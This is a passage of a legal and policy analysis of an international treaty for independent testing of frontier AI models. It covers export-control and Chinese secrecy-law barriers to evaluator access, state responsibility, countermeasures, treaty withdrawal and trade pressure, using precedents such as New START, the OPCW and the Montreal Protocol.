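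BIS has recently taken a wider view of its powers. Its November rule restricts foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and questions whether BIS has the authority for all of the change. The rule covers remote access to chips, not models, but BIS could easily claim similar power over remote access to models.

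Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks which models the government will want to control. The government could control a model only when it adds something that adversaries can't get elsewhere, or it could control any model with a sensitive ability. The second approach would cover nearly every frontier model, and those are the models an evaluator would want to test.

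### Chinese secrecy and data-export law

China has more laws that could stop a willing developer from submitting a model, and they overlap. No published case shows Beijing using them against a foreign test of an AI model, so how officials would apply them is partly guesswork.

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers sending controlled items abroad. It also covers Chinese companies or citizens providing them to foreign organisations or individuals, so, like the American rule, it can apply inside the country. The commerce ministry also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without a licence. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the ministry added personalised recommendation systems and some AI interface technology. The entries do not clearly cover a whole language model, but a cautious developer would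 ask the ministry first.

China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. An international evaluator is neither, although an official might see a body that checks treaty compliance as close to law enforcement. "Important data", a category that includes data bearing on national security and economic stability, can leave the country only after a security assessment by the CAC, the internet regulator. The assessment takes up to 45 working days once the CAC accepts the application, and officials can extend it. Since March 2024, companies have had to treat data as important only if the authorities have notified them or announced publicly that it is.

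Remote testing does not avoid the Chinese data rules. The CAC's guidance treats data stored in China as exported when someone abroad can query or download it, so the argument American lawyers make about remote access would be unlikely to succeed in China. Chinese companies sell access to their models abroad, so officials evidently do not treat ordinary model replies as important data. The developer's own safety tests, training records and logs are more likely to cause problems.

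Chinese state secrets law is the most serious risk for individuals. It covers science and technology as well as defence, and supplying secrets to a foreign body can lead to life imprisonment, or to the death penalty where the harm is especially grave. Officials can also classify information after it has been shared. Xue Feng, an American geologist, received an eight-year sentence in 2010 over a database on the Chinese oil industry, and his supporters said that the authorities had classified it only after the sale. An evaluator's staff could face the same problem if a test found that a model was good at attacking Chinese infrastructure, because officials might classify the finding after the staff had written it down.

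China has allowed foreign inspections before. For years its secrecy rules kept the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), from inspecting Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. Some of those firms had agreed to inspections when they registered with the PCAOB, but their government stopped them from complying. In 2020 Congress passed a law under which the companies could be removed from American exchanges if China kept blocking inspections. The two governments signed an agreement in August 2022, and that autumn more than 30 PCAOB staff spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong reading the audit files. China then rewrote its confidentiality rules for overseas listings.

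Audit files are much less sensitive than a frontier model, but a testing treaty could use a similar arrangement. The developer would keep its model and records in China, or put them in a secure facility in Hong Kong, and foreign staff would go there. The State Council could approve the arrangement in advance by regulation, so the developer would not need permission from several ministries before each test. The regulation should also settle the status of the results before testing begins.

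### Whether testing inside state A avoids the problem

Suppose the developer is willing to let the evaluator's whole team, including its staff from B, test the model. If A has American rules, those rules treat the activities in a test differently from one another.

| What happens in the test | Is it an export under the American rules? |
|---|---|
| Staff in N query the model remotely | Unsettled, but BIS's older guidance suggests not |
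| A national of B queries the model in the developer's building | Unsettled, for the same reason |
| A national of B reads source code or controlled training methods there | Yes, a deemed export to B |
| The evaluator takes a copy of the weights to N | Yes |
| The evaluator sends detailed results to B | Possibly, if they include controlled technology |

An export needs a licence only if A controls the item or has written to the developer about it. Under a letter like the one of 12 June, staff from N and B would need a licence for every testing activity in the table.

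On-site testing avoids the need to move weights abroad. It also means the evaluator doesn't have to build its own cluster, which A's chip controls might prevent. Since November, for example, American chipmakers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, unless the customer's headquarters or parent company is American. An evaluator based there would need American permission to buy them.

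But testing inside A's territory doesn't avoid restrictions based on the testers' nationality. Anyone from B who sees controlled code on the developer's premises has received an export. Training them to operate the cluster could also count as an export, because SLAC's *Deemed Export* includes hands-on training in the use of controlled equipment. Using only staff from friendly countries would help if A's restrictions depended on the country, but the June letter applied to all foreigners.

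A could avoid the deemed-export rule by admitting only its own citizens and permanent residents, and an evaluator's staff might include some permanent residents who were born in B. But B has little reason to trust a test that its rival's residents carried out in private.

The American arms export rules are stricter about a tester's background than the ordinary export rules, which are based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Under the ordinary rules, a tester who left B and became a citizen of N counts as a citizen of N. According to Boston College, the arms rules count every country where the person is or has ever been a citizen, and any where they are now a permanent resident. If A classified a model as military technology, that tester would always count as a national of B.

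### The exemption that state A would need

The home state could issue a licence for each test, but its officials could then delay or refuse any of them. A published exemption, or a general licence that anyone meeting its conditions can use without applying, would be more reliable. The United States already has an exemption for other inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* allows certain exports for those inspections and for nuclear safeguards.

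Adding the evaluator to this list would be a good start but would leave gaps. The paragraph on the IAEA and Euratom authorises exports of "commodities or software" and does not mention technology, which is the category that most often catches a foreign tester. An exemption for the evaluator should therefore:

- apply to everyone on the evaluator's approved staff list, whatever their nationality, as the 26 June letter did for the foreign employees of approved organisations;
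- cover weights, source code, training methods and the model's replies, and apply whether or not access counts as an export;
- override sanctions, arms export rules and any later letter to the developer, since an exemption from one set of controls would not lift the others;
- protect a developer that relies on it from penalties, so that the developer does not shut the evaluator out to be safe;
- let A object to a named person within a fixed time, after which the evaluator can send a replacement;
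- list the results that the evaluator may pass to B, perhaps the score and the type of danger but not working attack code.

A would find the first and last of these hardest to accept. It has reason to fear that B's intelligence service would question B's nationals when they went home, and A could not rule that out through any choice of staff. The division of work suggested earlier, in which B's nationals help write the tests and third-country staff run them, would reduce the risk. It would also make the exemption easier to draft, because A would only have to let B's nationals see the agreed results. B might have to grant an exemption too if its nationals drew on knowledge of weapons that B's law keeps secret.

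A will also want the power to suspend access in an emergency. In June, a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards led the government to cut off foreign testers who could have checked how serious the problem was. Rozenshtein similarly points out that some of Anthropic's foreign researchers might have been needed to fix it. An emergency clause could let A suspend ordinary foreign access immediately while keeping the evaluator's access open, perhaps only on site and under A's supervision. If A suspended the evaluator's access too, that suspension should end after a few days unless A gave the evaluator its reasons.

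BIS could write most of this into its own regulations fairly quickly, but a later administration could remove it just as quickly. An exemption in the implementing statute would bind the Commerce Department until Congress repealed it, and Congress could draft it together with the developer's duty to submit. Without an exemption, a developer in A could face a fine for withholding its model, and its executives could face prison if it handed the model over.

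## International remedies when a state withholds access

A home state that has promised access must still provide it even if its law gives it no power over the developer or its government changes its mind. Article 27 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) bars a party from using its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Under Article 46, a state can argue that its consent was invalid because giving it violated a domestic rule on who may conclude treaties, but only if the violation was obvious and the rule was fundamental. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

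In July 2008 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ordered the United States to prevent the execution of José Medellín while the court considered a further request from Mexico. Texas executed him that August, and in January 2009 the ICJ found that the United States had breached its order. American constitutional law determined what Texas had to do, but it gave the United States no defence against Mexico.

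### When a company's refusal becomes the state's breach

A developer that turns an evaluator away does not automatically put its home state in breach. *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, sets out the relevant rules. It is not a treaty, but courts rely on it heavily. Under its rules, a state is responsible for the conduct of its legislature, government and courts, but is responsible for a private company's conduct only if it has given the company governmental powers, directs or controls that conduct, or adopts it as its own.

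A state is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because the company depends on it financially. The International Law Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001) recalls that the ICJ refused to attribute all the conduct of the contras, the Nicaraguan rebels the United States supported, to the US government. A developer that sells most of its services to state A's armed forces would therefore still be acting as a private party if it refused a test.

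A is still responsible for its own response to the refusal. *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government* (Varga, 2020) describes this as responsibility for failing to prevent or redress private conduct, as distinct from responsibility for the conduct itself. Omissions count, so A could be in breach because its legislature never passed a testing statute or its national authority did not use its powers. A court that blocked a test would also put A in breach of a duty to "provide" access, though perhaps not of a duty to "ensure" it.

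A developer's refusal can also become the state's own act if the government endorses it. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the ICJ held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, but did not treat the initial attack as an act of Iran. It treated the continuing occupation as Iran's own act because Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it. B could make a similar argument if A's president praised the developer for keeping foreigners out and told officials not to intervene.

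A state that withholds access in breach of its obligations must stop the breach and repair the injury. Compensation would rarely amount to much, because it covers only damage measurable in money. The injured state has lost information about a model, and that information has no obvious price until the model harms somebody.

### Countermeasures

If no court has jurisdiction over A, B has to enforce the treaty itself, which it can do through countermeasures. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state, but is lawful because its purpose is to make that state comply with its own obligations. Before taking one, B must call on A to comply, give notice of the measure and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent measures to preserve its rights. The measure must be commensurate with the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. B may not use or threaten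 force, violate fundamental human rights or enter A's embassy. It must end the measure when A complies.

The United States took countermeasures after Russia refused inspections under New START, a treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons and let each inspect the other's bases. Russia stopped allowing inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, alleging American violations. In June 2023 the United States announced that it would withhold notifications about its missiles and data from missile tests, and revoke Russian inspectors' visas. Withholding the same kind of information as the other state is easy to defend as proportionate. But Russia did not readmit the inspectors, and each government knew less about the other's weapons until the treaty expired in 2026.

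Countermeasures are harder under a treaty with many parties because they may affect only obligations owed to the state in breach. B owes A, N and the other parties a duty to submit its models, so it could not respond to A by shutting out the evaluator. If the treaty allowed it, B could keep submitting its models and ask the evaluator to withhold the results from A.

B must also count as an injured state, meaning that the breach specifically affects it or radically changes every party's position. A's main rival could plausibly argue both, since it presumably opened its own laboratories because A had agreed to do the same. A party without frontier developers would have a weaker claim. It could still demand that A end the breach, but the commission left open whether it could take countermeasures. Some commission members feared that a broader right would lend legitimacy to the bullying of small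 states.

### Suspending the treaty

B can also stop performing the testing treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention if A commits a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Refusing access would almost certainly qualify. The other parties can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. B can suspend it on its own in relation to A if the breach specially affects B, or in relation to everyone if the breach radically changes every party's position.

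The procedure could take more than two years, longer than most models stay at the frontier. B must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months before acting. If A objects, the two must look for a peaceful settlement. If they have not reached one after 12 months, either can start conciliation, in which a five-member commission has up to another 12 months to issue a non-binding report. Drafters can avoid this procedure by writing their own rules on breach, which take priority over the default ones.

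### What existing treaties do about refusal

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out remedies for noncompliance. The Executive Council asks a state to correct a compliance problem by a deadline. If the state doesn't, the conference of all the parties can suspend its rights under the convention. The conference can also recommend collective measures. In especially grave cases, it takes the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

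In April 2020 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, and Syria did not. In April 2021 the conference of member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote, sit on the council or hold office. In November 2023 the conference recommended that members stop transferring certain chemicals and equipment to Syria.

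The suspension came four years after the attacks and did not make the Syrian government cooperate. Cooperation improved after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, an event that had little to do with Article XII. A state with frontier developers might readily accept losing its vote. Suspension would matter more if parties stood to lose something valuable, such as access to the results of tests on other countries' models.

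The IAEA's Statute relies more on the Security Council. The agency's board reports non-compliance to the council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem, the board can cut off technical help and ask for the return of nuclear material. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two North Korean sites it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced in March that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April.

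The IAEA's board could act against North Korea because the agency could not verify that no plutonium was missing. The board did not have to prove diversion. An AI treaty should copy this rule, because an evaluator that cannot access a model cannot prove that it is dangerous.

In May 1993 the UN Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before the notice period ended, after talks with the United States. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, and the IAEA made a second referral the following month. The council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes referral to the council as highly politicised and argues that AI requires faster responses.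 The North Korean case supports both points.

### The veto

A referral has even less force against a permanent member of the Security Council or a state that one of them protects. Sanctions need nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. In February 2017 a proposal to punish Syria for using chemical weapons won nine votes, but Russia and China vetoed it. A permanent member can also veto action against itself. After the ICJ ruled against the United States in the contras case in 1986, Nicaragua asked the council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

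The United States and China, the states whose refusal would matter most, could each veto Security Council action against them. The General Assembly could condemn a refusal but could not order sanctions. Drafters could instead make the consequences automatic. For example, a state that missed an access deadline would lose its treaty rights until the other parties voted to restore them.

### Security exceptions

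A state that withholds access might argue that it has not breached the treaty, because the treaty lets a party refuse access for reasons of national security. The strength of that argument depends largely on the treaty's wording. In 1986 the ICJ decided for itself whether American measures against Nicaragua were "necessary" for security, because the treaty between the two countries did not leave that judgment to the state taking them. Many other treaties allow any measures a state "considers" necessary, which gives its government far more freedom.

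Even when a treaty lets a state withhold access on security grounds, a court can require it to act in good faith. Djibouti sued France for refusing to hand over a judicial file about the death of a French judge, Bernard Borrel. Their treaty let either state refuse a request it considered harmful to its security or other essential interests. In 2008 the ICJ accepted the refusal but found that France had breached the treaty by not giving its reasons. An AI testing treaty could likewise require a party to explain each refusal, if necessary to a neutral panel with security clearance. The American power to deny chemical inspections would not be a defence of this kind, because it comes from a domestic statute rather than a treaty.

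### Leaving the treaty

A state that withholds access can escape its duties by withdrawing from the treaty. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party can leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give 12 months' notice. Most security treaties have a withdrawal clause. Finke (2026) surveyed such clauses in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* to see how states might leave an agreement capping the computing power used in training.

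| Treaty | Notice | Reason required | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | North Korea, though many parties do not recognise its exit |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The same | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | The same | Nobody |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Similar, and a state at war cannot leave until the conflict ends | Nobody |
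| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | None | United States, twice |

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from a frontier AI agreement. A state outside the agreement might suddenly obtain enough chips to catch up, and he wants the parties to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could realistically develop frontier AI. Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but the treaty sets three.

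A four-month notice period for withdrawal is too short for a testing treaty. A developer expecting a bad result could delay the evaluator while its government gave notice, then release the model once the treaty no longer applied. The withdrawing state would still be responsible for having refused access while it was bound, but a claim against it would be of little use to another state after the release. The treaty could borrow an idea from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and delay any withdrawal until the evaluator had finished the tests it had already requested.

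A state that withholds access might also claim that a fundamental change of circumstances had released it from the treaty. Finke describes one likely scenario, in which a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties. The Vienna Convention recognises only changes that the parties did not foresee, so mentioning that risk in the treaty would weaken the claim.

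States can also withdraw from a court's jurisdiction. In March 2005, less than a year after the ICJ ruled for Medellín and the other Mexican prisoners, the United States withdrew from the protocol under which Mexico had sued. A state's consent to a court's jurisdiction should therefore last at least as long as the access duty it supports.

### States that never joined

A treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state accepts them in writing. A non-party still has duties under customary law, such as the duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights, but these do not include admitting an evaluator. The other states have to make joining more attractive than staying out, mainly through trade.

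The Montreal Protocol is the most successful example. From 1990 its parties banned imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they banned exports to them. A non-party could avoid the restrictions if the parties found that it met the protocol's limits. South Korea, whose electronics industry depended on the chemicals, joined in 1992. Every UN member eventually became a party.

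The protocol could enter into force only when ratified by at least 11 states that accounted for two thirds of world consumption, so its parties made up most of the market from the start. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, so a party that stopped buying from a non-party had an alternative.

Trager and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI. An International AI Organization would audit governments and certify those whose AI regulation met a common standard. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states advanced chips. The United States can similarly bar a country's airlines if its government does not meet international aviation safety standards. The organization would not need a treaty, since each state would enforce the standard through its own trade laws.

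States might adopt the standard but fail to enforce it, so one proposal is to make the trade bans themselves a condition of certification. A state that traded freely with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Supporters of the proposal acknowledge that this could backfire, because if one important market left, others might follow to keep trading with it, and the arrangement could collapse.

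The proposal's main weakness for B is that A's own regulator would deal with A's developers. This would protect the developers' secrets, but B would learn only that A was certified. Unless certification required A to admit the evaluator, B would still have no independent test of the model it was worried about.

The import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for banned chemicals, but nobody can tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol decided in 1993 that it was not feasible to ban products made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them. An AI ban should probably cover only models and services that give direct access to them.

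### World Trade Organization rules

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid import and export bans and require members to treat one another's products alike. One exception lets members restrict trade where necessary to protect human life or health, as long as the measure is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. To judge necessity, a panel considers the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions they propose would fit the WTO exceptions, although they accept that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all.

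The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but found it discriminatory, because the United States had insisted on essentially its own methods and had negotiated seriously with only some exporters. The United States then agreed to certify programmes that were comparably effective, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban against a challenge from Malaysia. Governments can therefore make imports depend on another government's policies, if they apply the rule fairly. An importing state would find it easier to rely on an international certificate than to judge a rival's regulation itself.

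A's best reply would be that B could take the less restrictive step of testing each model before it goes on sale in B. If the developer offered its model to the evaluator and B still banned it because A was uncertified, the ban would look excessive. B could answer that certification also covers models that A's developers never export, but it would then have to explain how an import ban protects people from those models.

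The security exception is less dependable than it seems. It covers action that a member "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory but held that panels can decide whether an emergency exists. In December 2022 other panels found no such emergency and rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. Ordinary rivalry between A and B would probably not count as an emergency, but an earlier attack by a model on computers in B might.

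Even if B lost, it could leave the ruling unresolved by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. The United States did this with the steel rulings. A could still retaliate with restrictions of its own.

### When the home state controls the supply

Trade pressure works if the state outside the treaty needs the other states' markets more than they need its products. With frontier AI, the reverse may be true. If A were the United States and stayed out, treaty members that banned American models would put their own companies at a disadvantage. A could also retaliate by cutting off its models and chips, and it has shown that it can do so quickly, since the June 2026 export letter led Anthropic to switch off two models within hours.

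A state that withholds access is vulnerable to outside pressure because no country makes advanced chips alone. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas every item on the international list of nuclear dual-use goods has at least six manufacturers. American chip designers depend heavily on factories in Taiwan, which use machines made by only one company, in the Netherlands. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could put real pressure on the United States, but both depend on it for their security.

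If A were China, threats to withhold chips would have less effect because the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to it. Offering to relax those restrictions in return for testing might achieve more. The offer would be lawful, since a state can attach conditions to a licence that it has no duty to grant, but the United States would have to accept Chinese companies training stronger models.

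### What state B can lawfully do

Suppose states A and B are parties to the testing treaty, a developer in A has refused to submit an unreleased model, and A has no statute that covers unreleased models. B can immediately demand access from A and take the dispute to the treaty body, or to a court if A has accepted its jurisdiction. After giving notice and offering to negotiate, B can also suspend obligations it owes to A alone, such as sharing data under a bilateral science agreement, provided the response is proportionate. It can also start the procedure for suspending the testing treaty.

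A trade measure would be riskier. Mexico once taxed certain American sweeteners to press the United States to comply with the North American trade agreement, and in 2006 the Appellate Body held that WTO rules did not excuse the tax. B would have a stronger argument if the testing treaty listed the trade measures parties could take after a breach, because A would have agreed to them in advance.

These remedies would not let state B send its own testers into state A or attack the data centre that holds the model. The strongest lawful pressure on the developer would probably still be a ban on selling any model in B without the evaluator's certificate, which B could enforce whatever A's government did.

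If A never joined the treaty, its refusal breaks no promise, so B cannot claim a breach or take countermeasures. B would itself violate international law if it stopped sharing data that the science agreement required it to share. It can still take unfriendly steps that it has not promised to avoid, such as ending voluntary research cooperation or refusing to sell chip components, as far as WTO rules permit. It can also apply its certificate rule to A's developer, provided the rule covers every country's models equally.

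B's most useful option may be to negotiate with A for a single test, perhaps offering to submit one of its own models in return. B could also offer the developer access to its market directly. If the developer agreed, the evaluator in N could test the model without A joining the treaty, unless A used its export controls to block the test.
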